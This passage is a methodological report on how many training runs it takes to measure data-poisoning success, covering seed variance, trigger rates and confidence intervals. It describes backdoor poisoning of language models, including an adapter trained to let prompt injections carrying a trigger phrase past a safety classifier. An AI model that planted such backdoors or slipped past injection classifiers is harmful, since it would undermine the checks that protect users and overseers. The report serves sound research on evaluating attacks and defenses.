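# How Many Training Runs It Takes to Measure the Success of a Data Poisoning Attack

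## What a poisoning success rate measures and why each measurement needs a trained model

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters a small part of a training dataset. The victim, unaware of the change, trains a model on the dataset and puts it to use. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Large models now learn from web data that nobody has checked by hand, and controlling a small part of that data may be enough for an attack. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domain names that the collection still listed.

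Some attackers want to lower a model's general accuracy. For example, a spammer can send junk mail padded with words from ordinary correspondence, so that a spam filter trained on it starts to block legitimate messages. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to mislabel one particular test input, the target, and to seem normal otherwise. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping et al., 2020) gives the example of a model that labels a photograph of a parrot "dog" but still recognizes eagles and owls. In a backdoor attack, the model learns from the poisoned data to react to a trigger, a mark that the attacker can later add to any input. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol on it.

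### One measurement from start to finish

Huang and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

The experimenter, acting as the attacker, chooses a target, such as one bird photograph from the test images, and a wrong label for it, such as "dog". The attacker then computes the poisoned examples, a step called crafting. This means taking 500 dog photographs, 1% of the training data, and shifting their colours and pixels so slightly that each still looks like a dog and keeps its correct label. Attacks that leave the labels correct are called "clean-label". Finding the right shifts took about six hours on a graphics processor.

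The victim, a new network with random initial weights, then trains on the poisoned dataset for 200 passes. The experimenter can test the attack only after training finishes, by giving the network the unaltered bird photograph and checking which label it predicts. The attack succeeds if the label is "dog" and fails if it is anything else, including another wrong label.

A victim run is one such complete training. Its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Its outcome, called run success, is either yes or no. The attacker's aim determines what counts as a yes. In a different experiment, where the attacker only wanted to hide an image's true class, Huang and colleagues accepted any wrong label.

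A poisoned dataset can be used in more than one victim run. Huang and colleagues crafted ten poisoned datasets, one for each of ten target birds, and trained six networks with different seeds on each dataset. In most of these 60 victim runs, the network classified the target bird as a dog.

### Attacks on finished models

Much of the research on fooling neural networks concerns evasion attacks, which target a model that already exists. The attacker repeatedly alters the input, for instance a few pixels of the bird photograph, and queries the same model until it gives a wrong answer. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries even when the attacker sees only the model's answers. Each query takes one pass through the network, which is far less computation than training it.

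A poisoning attacker has no model to query, because the model under attack does not exist until training ends. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction, noting that an evasion attacker modifies the target directly and needs neither a poisoned dataset nor retraining. Every change to the poison requires training a new victim model, and so does every repetition of the same poison with a new seed.

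The need to retrain limits how many trials an experiment includes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-examined well-known attacks, they found that the original papers had tested three of them on CIFAR-10 with 10, 30 and 50 trials. They used 100 per experiment and described that number as a compromise, since each trial requires retraining a classifier. For networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, which is twice the size of CIFAR-10, they used 25.

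### The attack as a two-level problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimization problem nested inside another. In a form close to that of Huang and colleagues, with the seed written out:

$$
D_p^{*}=\arg\min_{D_p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t,\,y_{\text{adv}};\,\theta_s(D_p)\big)\Big]
\quad\text{where}\quad
\theta_s(D_p)\approx\arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{train}}\big(D_c\cup D_p;\,\theta\big)
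$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned examples, $x_t$ the target and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants it to get. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which starts from seed $s$ and finds weights $\theta_s$ that fit the whole dataset well. The left-hand part is the attacker's search for poison that makes the adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ small after training, so that the trained model tends to give the target the wrong label. The loss is averaged over seeds, written $\mathbb{E}_s$, because the attacker does not know which starting weights and data order the victim will draw.

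The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop in which the attacker trains a model on the current poison, examines the result, adjusts the poison, and trains again. The attacker can use the same scheme to lower general accuracy, by maximizing the model's overall loss, or to plant a backdoor, by replacing $x_t$ with inputs that contain the trigger.

Followed exactly, the loop would require a full training run for every small adjustment to the poison. Huang and colleagues instead approximate it with 24 surrogates, which are stand-in models at different stages of training. They look only two training steps ahead in each surrogate and average the results. They also restart surrogates from new random weights, because poison crafted against a single network tends to fit that network and fail on others. Crafting the poison therefore doesn't require complete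 training runs, but checking whether it works on a victim still does.

### The success rate and its two populations

With these symbols the success rate of an attack is

$$
p=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{f\big(x_t;\,\theta_s(D_p^{(t)})\big)=y_{\text{adv}}^{(t)}\big\}\Big]
$$

The expression $f(x_t;\theta)$ is the label that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the target, and the bracket equals 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The formula averages the bracket over seeds drawn from a population $\mathcal{S}$ and over targets drawn from a population $\mathcal{T}$, where each target has its own wrong label and its own poison. An experimenter estimates $p$ by the share of victim runs that succeed. The attack's success rate is defined only once $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ are specified.

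The choice of targets can change the measured success rate a great deal. Xu and colleagues took 100 airplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to turn each into every one of the nine other classes, with eight random initializations per attempt (7,200 victim runs in total, calculated here from their description). The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely. The attack succeeded every time in 58.67% of the cases and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%. How clean models classify an image during training partly predicts how hard it is to attack. For images that clean models classified correctly and confidently throughout training, average success fell as low as 47.28% for some classes, compared with 93.83% for images on which clean models wavered.

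Older papers often drew their targets from a narrow population without much comment. One attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues re-examined had mostly used frogs as the poisoned class and airplanes as the target class, and another had used only ships and frogs. The success rates changed dramatically when the pairs of classes were drawn at random.

How a study handles random seeds also matters. Huang and colleagues used a new seed for each victim run in their from-scratch experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues drew one of ten saved models for each trial when they re-created the original tests. In experiments where the victim trains only the last layer of an existing network, Xu and colleagues made a single attempt per target, because the mostly fixed starting point leaves little randomness.

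The success rate to measure also depends on what the attacker knows. The theoretical paper *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) distinguishes attackers who see the learner's random choices before they design the poison from attackers who do not. It proves that a learner designed for the purpose can do as well against the first kind as against the second. With an ordinary neural network, however, an attacker who knows the seed can fit the poison to that one training run, and an average over other seeds would then measure a different threat.

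### Run success and trigger rate

For backdoor attacks, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, defines the attack success rate as the fraction of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor in a poisoned model. This rate is a property of one trained model. "Trigger rate" is a better name for it, because the literature also uses "attack success rate" for the share of victim runs in which the attack succeeds.

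A single paper can use both meanings. For targeted attacks, Han and colleagues report the share of 20 poisoned datasets on which the trained model gave the single target the attacker's label, so a rate of 5% means one success. For backdoors, they report the share of 9,000 triggered test images that the model puts in the attacker's class, averaged over ten runs. A reader who sees the two percentages under the same column heading could easily mistake them for equally reliable measurements.

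If an experimenter trains one backdoored model and the trigger works on 950 of 1,000 triggered inputs, the model's trigger rate is 95%, give or take a percentage point or two. Testing another 1,000 inputs would make this estimate more precise, but it would still come from one victim run and wouldn't show what rate a model trained with another seed would have. How much the rate varies between seeds depends on the backdoor. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) gives trigger rates over five seeds for four backdoors. Three of them varied by less than half a percentage point, while the fourth, WaNet, ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

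Experimenters can use a threshold on the trigger rate to decide whether a run succeeded. In experiments on language models that call software tools, *SilentCall* (2026) counts a backdoor as installed if the trigger rate is at least 90%. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a model with a trigger rate of 89% is still unsafe, but it lets experimenters classify each victim run as a success or a failure. They can then calculate the share of runs in which the backdoor takes hold, which an average trigger rate does not reveal.

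### Defenses and adaptive attacks

A defense is a measure meant to stop a poisoning attack from working. Abad and colleagues sort defenses by whether they clean the data before training, change the training itself, or inspect or repair the finished model. This stage affects how many training runs a test needs. A repair can start from an existing poisoned model, so several repairs can share one victim run. A filter that removes suspicious examples produces a new dataset, so testing it requires training a model on that dataset to see whether the attack still works.

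An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues for testing against such attacks in a neighbouring field, which studies attacks that hide instructions in text a language model reads. Attacks that ignore the defense give a useful baseline, but a resourceful opponent will optimize against whatever defense is in place. For evasion attacks, NIST cites a study in which attacks designed for each defense broke 13 published defenses. Only about 58% of the backdoor defenses in Abad and colleagues' review came with a test against an adaptive attacker.

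Part of the reason may be the number of trainings. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for collections of captioned images against three attacks, each in its original form and seven adapted forms, for 24 versions in all. They trained models on each version with and without the filter, using three seeds. By this report's count, one table of results therefore took 24 × 2 × 3 = 144 trainings, or fewer if some filtered datasets were identical.

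The unfiltered half of those runs is needed to tell whether a low trigger rate is due to the filter. One adaptation of a backdoor called BadCLIP++ cut the share of poisoned examples that the filter caught from 100% to 1%, yet the trigger rate after filtering was still only 10.20%. The filter wasn't the reason, because without it the adapted attack reached just 8.07%, compared with 87.40% for the original. The changes that hid the poison from the filter had also made it mostly ineffective.

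### Standard error and confidence interval

If an attack's true success rate is 60%, an experimenter who trains ten victim models may well see five successes, or eight. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true rate due to sampling, and it shrinks as the number of independent runs grows.

A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true rate. That percentage describes the procedure, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a single published range contains the true rate.

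The number after "±" in a table may be a standard error or a standard deviation rather than the half-width of a 95% interval. Schwarzschild and colleagues report one standard error on each side, so their 92.00 ± 2.71% for one attack is about half as wide as a 95% interval would be. Han and colleagues report the standard deviation over ten runs in their backdoor results. This measures how much single runs vary, which is larger than the standard error of their average.

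## How much the outcome changes from one training run to the next

Two victims can train the same network on the same poisoned dataset and end up with models that give the target different labels. This almost never happens with some attacks, but with others the outcome depends largely on the random seed. A single run is hard to interpret until the experimenter knows which kind of attack they are testing.

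### Where the randomness comes from

A victim run includes random choices at several points, and each of them can change the label that the model gives the target.

- Training begins from random initial weights. Each network therefore starts with different boundaries between the classes, and usually finishes with different ones too.
- The victim shuffles the data before each pass and updates the weights after every small batch. The order determines which poisoned examples share a batch and how much clean data comes after them.
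- Many victims use augmentation, which means randomly flipping or cropping the training images. A crop can remove part of the pattern that the attacker added to a poisoned image.
- Some defenses contain random steps of their own. A defense may add noise to the weight updates, or train several models on random subsets of the data, in which case chance determines how much poison each subset contains.
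- Graphics processors carry out some calculations in a way that is fast but not exactly repeatable, so tiny numerical differences appear even between runs with the same seed.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that the hardware effect changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%. Setting a random seed does not control this effect, but a victim can switch it off, which makes training about 15% slower.

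One study compared the sources of randomness by varying one at a time and holding the others fixed, training 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for each source. The results were nearly the same whether the study varied the initial weights, the data order, the augmentation or only the hardware effect. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and two networks gave different labels to between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images. When all the sources varied at once, the figures were 0.26 points and 10.7%. The effects of the sources evidently aren't additive, since any one source produces almost the whole effect.

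Summers and Dinneen attribute this to the instability of training, which makes tiny differences grow. They changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows and kept everything else identical. After three passes through the data, the two networks' accuracies were more than ten points apart. By the end, both were at about 90%. Yet over 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the images, as if they had started from new random weights.

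Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, confirm that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect fades quickly as training proceeds. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, still saw nearly the full variation when they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes. The two findings are probably compatible, because a new data order keeps adding differences in every remaining pass. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also reports that changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, of a 300-million-parameter language model gives almost the full spread in loss.

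### One target changes while accuracy barely moves

Training runs with nearly the same accuracy can differ on many individual predictions. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. Both were classified correctly in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. Most images showed similar independence, so in any one run, extra errors on some images are nearly offset by extra correct predictions on others.

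Write $\varepsilon_i$ for the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy on $n$ test images is

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)
$$

For Jordan's networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured one was 0.149. A calculation made for this report uses the formula to estimate how many images two networks differ on. With 10,000 test images, the sum in the formula is (0.00145 × 10,000)², or about 210. Two runs differ on whether they get image $i$ right with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so two networks differ on about 2 × 210 = 420 images. Their total numbers of correct answers typically differ by only about √2 × 14.9 = 21, because most of these differences cancel. A targeted attack succeeds or fails on one image,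 so there are no other images to cancel out a difference between runs.

A simple model, also made for this report, shows what poison does to such an image. Let the margin be the network's score for the attacker's label minus its highest score for any other label, so that a run succeeds when the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin varies between runs along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The success rate is then

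$$
p=\Phi(\mu/\sigma)
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Poison raises $\mu$. If the mean margin is zero, half of the runs succeed. At one standard deviation above zero the rate is 84%, at two it is 98%, and at three it is 99.9%. Weak poison leaves the target so far from the boundary that every seed fails, and strong poison pushes it so far across that every seed succeeds. The seed matters in between. General accuracy hardly responds in any of these cases, because the attacker designed the poison to affect one input.

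### When many inputs change together

Jordan found independent errors in standard training, when testing on images like those in the training set. One exception was fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large on a small task. Over 1,000 runs, some were consistently better than others, and accuracy could differ by more than 15 points.

Le and Cao (2026) report a more extreme case in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits, then used a program that tries to prove, for each of 100 images, that no small alteration could change the network's answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because they stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%. The share of images with a proof averaged 54.3% and had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, so some networks were much easier to certify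 than others. If the 100 images had varied independently, that standard deviation would have been at most √(0.543 × 0.457 / 100), or 5 points, by this report's calculation.

Backdoors are among these exceptions because all triggered inputs depend on the same learned association. If a model hasn't learned the trigger well, many triggered inputs fail at once, so trigger rates can vary widely between runs. Fine-tuning an adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts a language model, can bring similar uncertainty even without poison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes adapter training runs that differed only in the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, which accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions.

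### Label flipping on a small neural network

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, mainly attacked linear models. They averaged their results over four runs, and in most cases all four models made exactly the same number of mistakes. Summers and Dinneen's experiments help explain why. When they changed one bit in the starting weights of a linear model, training ended in practically the same place and no test prediction changed, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

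Suya and colleagues then tried a small neural network that classified handwritten ones and sevens. As a baseline they used label flipping, in which the attacker adds images of ones labeled "seven" so that the trained network misclassifies ones. They ran each setting four times. With the same initial weights and batch size, different runs gave "wildly varying error rates", which they attributed to the order of the batches. The results also fluctuated strongly when they changed only the initial weights.

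The variation between runs made it hard for Suya and colleagues to compare label flipping with their own attack. They therefore used the whole dataset for every update, instead of batches, and gave the attacker's models the same initial weights as the victim's. The comparison became stable, and their attack clearly won under those conditions. This didn't show how often either attack would work on a real victim, who would use batches and whose initial weights the attacker wouldn't know. In a further test with ten seeds and initial weights unknown to the attacker, their attack still beat label flipping, but it was less effective and its results varied a lot. They suggest that some initial weights already make the model more likely to misread 1s, so less poison is needed.

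### A backdoor that appears gradually

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, examines in detail how the amount of poison and the seed interact. The attack targets an adapter for Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The adapter classifies user prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts meant to hijack a language model. Lelle started with 546 clean training examples and added copies of injection prompts, each beginning with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labeled "benign". The trigger rate is the share of 60 injection prompts in the test set that the model lets through when they begin with the same phrase.

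Lelle first trained one adapter at each of six poison counts. The trigger rate was 1.7% with no poisoned examples, 0% with 3 or 5, 1.7% with 10, and 100% with 25 or 50. The backdoor seemed to switch on abruptly between 10 and 25. Lelle then trained three adapters with different seeds at every count from 15 to 24, for a total of 30.

| Poisoned examples | Mean trigger rate | Standard deviation over three seeds | Mean accuracy on clean prompts |
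|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points | 94.5% |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 points | 96.6% |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 points | 95.1% |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 points | 95.7% |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points | 95.4% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points | 96.3% |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 points | 95.1% |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points | 96.8% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points | 95.7% |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points | 95.7% |

The trigger rate now rose gradually instead of jumping. Much of this change came from testing more closely spaced numbers of poisoned examples. Lelle also reports results for two single adapters from one seed, with trigger rates of 25% at 15 poisoned examples and 53% at 20, so one seed would also have shown a gradual rise. The extra seeds showed how much the rate varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points at 22 poisoned examples and 2.4 points at 23.

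Chance variation in the 60 test prompts doesn't explain the larger figure. If each prompt's result changed independently from run to run, the trigger rate at 22 examples would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.689 × 0.311 / 60), or 6 points (a calculation made for this report). The same formula gives 3.6 points at 23 examples, so the spread there was no larger than independent changes could produce. The difference in spread between 22 and 23 examples is probably exaggerated, though, because a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. The average trigger rate was also lower at 22 examples than at 21, although adding poison is unlikely to weaken the backdoor.

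Lelle's seed set the adapter's initial weights, the data order, and which injection prompts to poison. Lelle attributes the large variation between 18 and 22 examples to the choice of prompts, arguing that some are more effective as poison than others. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it because all three things changed together. The figures describe an attacker who chooses new prompts to poison at random for each victim. Isolating training randomness would require training several adapters on the same poisoned dataset.

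Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at every count, whether the backdoor worked a third of the time or almost always.

### The transition region

An attack's transition region is the range of poison amounts over which it goes from rarely working to nearly always working. In Lelle's main experiment, this region starts somewhere above 10 poisoned examples and ends at about 23. Its position depends on the model. With 5 poisoned examples, the trigger rate was 58% on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, compared with zero on the smaller model. On the larger model, 15 examples were enough for a reliable backdoor.

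In *SilentCall*, the region where the outcome depends on the seed lay at much larger numbers of poisoned examples. The experiments consisted of 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 harmless ones. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the experiments used four seeds for each combination of poisoned and harmless examples. The backdoor took hold with some seeds and not others, and the training loss did not indicate which.

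Lelle's runs often ended with a half-working backdoor. In *SilentCall*, the amount of poison affected whether a backdoor took hold but not how strong it then was, so runs fell more nearly into two groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports the same kind of split in networks trained to add numbers. At many model sizes, some seeds produced networks that handled longer numbers well, while others produced networks that did so poorly. A curve drawn from one seed per size could rise smoothly or jump, depending on which group each run fell into. The shape of a curve drawn from one seed per poison amount could depend on chance in the same way.

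### Why some backdoors hardly vary

In the seed test in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, three of the four backdoors (BadNets, Blend and BppAttack) hardly varied. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, their trigger rates were 100%, 99.8% and 99.8% in the study's main results, which rest on one run per configuration. Their stability is weak evidence against the variation described above because they were saturated, meaning that the model had learned the trigger so thoroughly that ordinary differences between runs no longer mattered.

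The arithmetic of a yes-or-no outcome leads to the same expectation. If a run succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its outcome, counted as 1 or 0, is

$$
\mathrm{Var}=p(1-p)
$$

The outcome varies most between training runs when the attack succeeds half the time ($p=0.5$), with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 30 points at a 90% success rate and 10 points at 99%, because runs rarely differ when the attack almost always works.

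A trigger rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so for it the formula gives an upper limit. Call the rate of one run $R$ and its average over seeds $m$. Since $R^2$ is never larger than $R$ in this range,

$$
\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}[R^2]-m^2\le m-m^2=m(1-m)
$$

If the trigger rate averages p across runs, its variance is at most p(1 − p), and it reaches that limit only if every run ends at exactly 0 or 1. For an average of 99.8%, the standard deviation therefore can't exceed 4.5 points, whatever the attack. For Lelle's average of 68.9% with 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation can't exceed 46 points, and the measured value was 21.7 points, a little under half of that.

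Runs with a middling average trigger rate can therefore vary widely, but they don't always. When Lelle trained smaller adapters, with half the usual rank (a measure of how much an adapter can change the model), 25 poisoned examples gave an average trigger rate of 52.8%. All three seeds gave similar rates, so each run had learned the backdoor about half as well as possible.

The fourth attack in the seed test, WaNet, marks its triggered images by warping them slightly. Its results were the only ones that varied widely, and two of its five runs produced a clearly weaker backdoor. But the single WaNet run in the main results had reached 98.5%, so a reader would reasonably have thought that attack was saturated too.

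The test also left out the configurations in which large variation was most likely. In the same main results, an attack called Adap-Patch had a trigger rate of 30.1% on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison and 92.2% with only 0.3%. One run at each amount isn't enough to tell whether the attack works better with less poison or one of the two runs was unusual.

### What a pilot of a few seeds can show

An experimenter can check which case applies by running a pilot of a few victim runs at the planned amount of poison. If the outcomes differ, the attack isn't saturated, and one run's result can't represent the others. Matching outcomes are weaker evidence, because a small pilot can miss the variation by chance. The table, calculated for this report, gives the chance that a pilot with yes-or-no outcomes contains at least one success and one failure. For $n$ independent runs that each succeed with probability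 $p$, this chance is $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$.

| True success rate | Mixed outcomes in three runs | Mixed outcomes in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 80% | 48% | 67% |
| 90% | 27% | 41% |
| 95% | 14% | 23% |

Five runs will usually include at least one failure if an attack works half of the time, but more often than not they will all succeed if it works nine times in ten. If two in five WaNet training runs really produce a weak backdoor, a pilot with three seeds has a 22% chance (0.6³) of producing only strong ones.

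For backdoors, the trigger rates are more informative than a count of successes. Five rates above 99% are better evidence of saturation than five runs that passed a threshold of 90%, and a single rate of 40% shows that the backdoor is incomplete. Still, a pilot measures only the effects of randomness that varies between its runs. If every run uses the same poisoned dataset, the pilot can't show how much the choice of poisoned examples matters. If the defense has random steps, they need new seeds as well.

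A pilot's estimate of this variation also applies only to the amount of poison and the model tested. In Lelle's experiments, a pilot with 25 poisoned examples would have shown an almost perfectly stable attack, but with 20 the same attack was in the middle of its transition region. An experimenter who plans to vary the amount of poison should therefore run the pilot at several amounts, including some at which the attack is expected to fail.

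## How many runs a success rate or a comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter has one poisoned dataset and trains $n$ victims on it, each with a new seed. If $X$ runs succeed, the estimated success rate is $\hat p=X/n$. The outcomes are independent, so their variances of $p(1-p)$ add up, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{n^2}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat p)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
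$$

With ten runs and a true success rate of 60%, the standard error of the measured rate is 15 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is not true when a study groups its runs by target.

### Where the usual interval fails

The textbook 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The true rate is unknown, so the experimenter calculates the standard error from $\hat p$. The interval is unreliable when $\hat p$ is near 0 or 1. If all ten runs succeed, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. With nine successes, it extends from 71% to 109%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in error bars for language models tested on only 20 questions.

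An attack with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in all of ten runs 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). By this report's calculation, the nominal 95% Wald interval from ten runs therefore contains the true rate in only 65% of repetitions.

The Wald interval is safer at middling success rates but still unreliable. For a true rate of 50%, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates that the interval contains the true rate 89.1% of the time with 10 runs, 95.1% with 17 and 91.9% with 40. These percentages vary unevenly because $n$ runs can produce only $n+1$ different success counts, so a small change in $n$ can move a likely count just outside the range of counts whose intervals contain the true rate, or just inside it. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval once the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10, a condition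 that 40 runs at 50% easily meet.

### Two better intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the substitution. It consists of every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself implies. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with $z=1.96$, gives

$$
\frac{X+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z\sqrt n}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}
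$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. When $X=x$, its limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$
P(X\ge x\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le x\mid p_U)=0.025
$$

If no run succeeds the lower limit is 0, and if every run succeeds the upper limit is 1.

If an attack succeeds in eight of ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate has its centre at (8 + 1.92) / (10 + 3.84) = 0.717 and a half-width of 0.227, so it extends from 49% to 94%. The Clopper-Pearson interval extends from 44% to 97%. Its lower limit is 44% because an attack with a true rate of 44.4% has a 2.5% chance of eight or more successes in ten runs.

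| Method | 8 of 10 runs succeed | 10 of 10 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 44% to 97% | 69% to 100% |

For up to 40 runs, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a very similar Bayesian one. They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its 95% interval usually contains the true rate more than 95% of the time and is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

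Wilson intervals can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time when that rate is very close to 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 1.7%, a Wilson interval from ten runs contains it only 84% of the time (calculated here), because a single success raises the lower limit to 1.8%. Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider, but they are guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Wilson is the sensible default for describing an attack, but someone who wants to show that a defense keeps an attack below a stated rate should use Clopper-Pearson and accept the extra width.

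### When no run succeeds

An attack with success rate $p$ fails in all of $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that the data leave plausible is the one for which this probability is still 5%. Setting $(1-U)^n=0.05$ gives the one-sided 95% upper bound

$$
U=1-0.05^{1/n}
$$

The bound after exactly one success comes from the same reasoning, with the probability of at most one success set to 5%.

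| Victim runs | Upper bound if none succeeds | Upper bound if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

Five failures in five runs are therefore compatible with an attack that works almost half the time. By the same bound, if all five runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%.

For more than about 30 runs, $3/n$ is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

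To show that a success rate is below some limit $p_0$, the experimenter needs at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p_0)$ runs without a success. That is 59 runs for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the last figure for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. The experimenter has to fix the number of runs in advance, since stopping when the results look good requires a different calculation.

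Planning exactly 59 runs to show that an attack's success rate is below 5% is risky, because even one success would prevent that conclusion. If the true rate is 1%, there is only a 55% chance that all 59 runs fail. With 93 runs, an experimenter can tolerate one success and still show a rate below 5%. At the same true rate, that plan works 76% of the time.

Some authors report a two-sided limit, $1-0.025^{1/n}$, which is slightly higher (31% instead of 26% for ten runs). *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives both formulas and warns against using the bootstrap here. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, so if they are all zeros, every new sample is all zeros too.

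Zero successes is much stronger evidence that an attack rarely works when the number of runs is large. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether AI research agents would draw false conclusions from doctored datasets they found online. When the agents had to audit where each dataset came from, the attack never fully succeeded in 150 runs, which puts the upper bound on its rate of full success at 2%. This bound applies to the average over three AI systems and five topics, so the rate for one combination could be higher. The experiment involved no training, so its 150 runs took far less compute than training 150 victim models would.

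### Runs for a chosen precision

Setting the half-width of the interval to $h$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$
n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}
$$

The Wald formula is accurate enough for planning when the number of runs it gives is large. Measuring a rate near 50% to within ±10 points takes about 96 runs, and measuring it to within ±5 points takes 385. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. A rate near 90% takes only 139 runs for ±5 points because its outcomes vary less. An experimenter who doesn't know the rate in advance should plan for 50%.

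Poisoning papers commonly use ten victim runs. At a success rate of 50%, the Wilson formula gives a margin of about ±26 points for ten runs and ±20 points for twenty.

### Comparing two conditions

A test of a defense compares two success rates, for example with and without a filter. Both estimates are uncertain, so comparing them takes more runs than estimating either rate alone.

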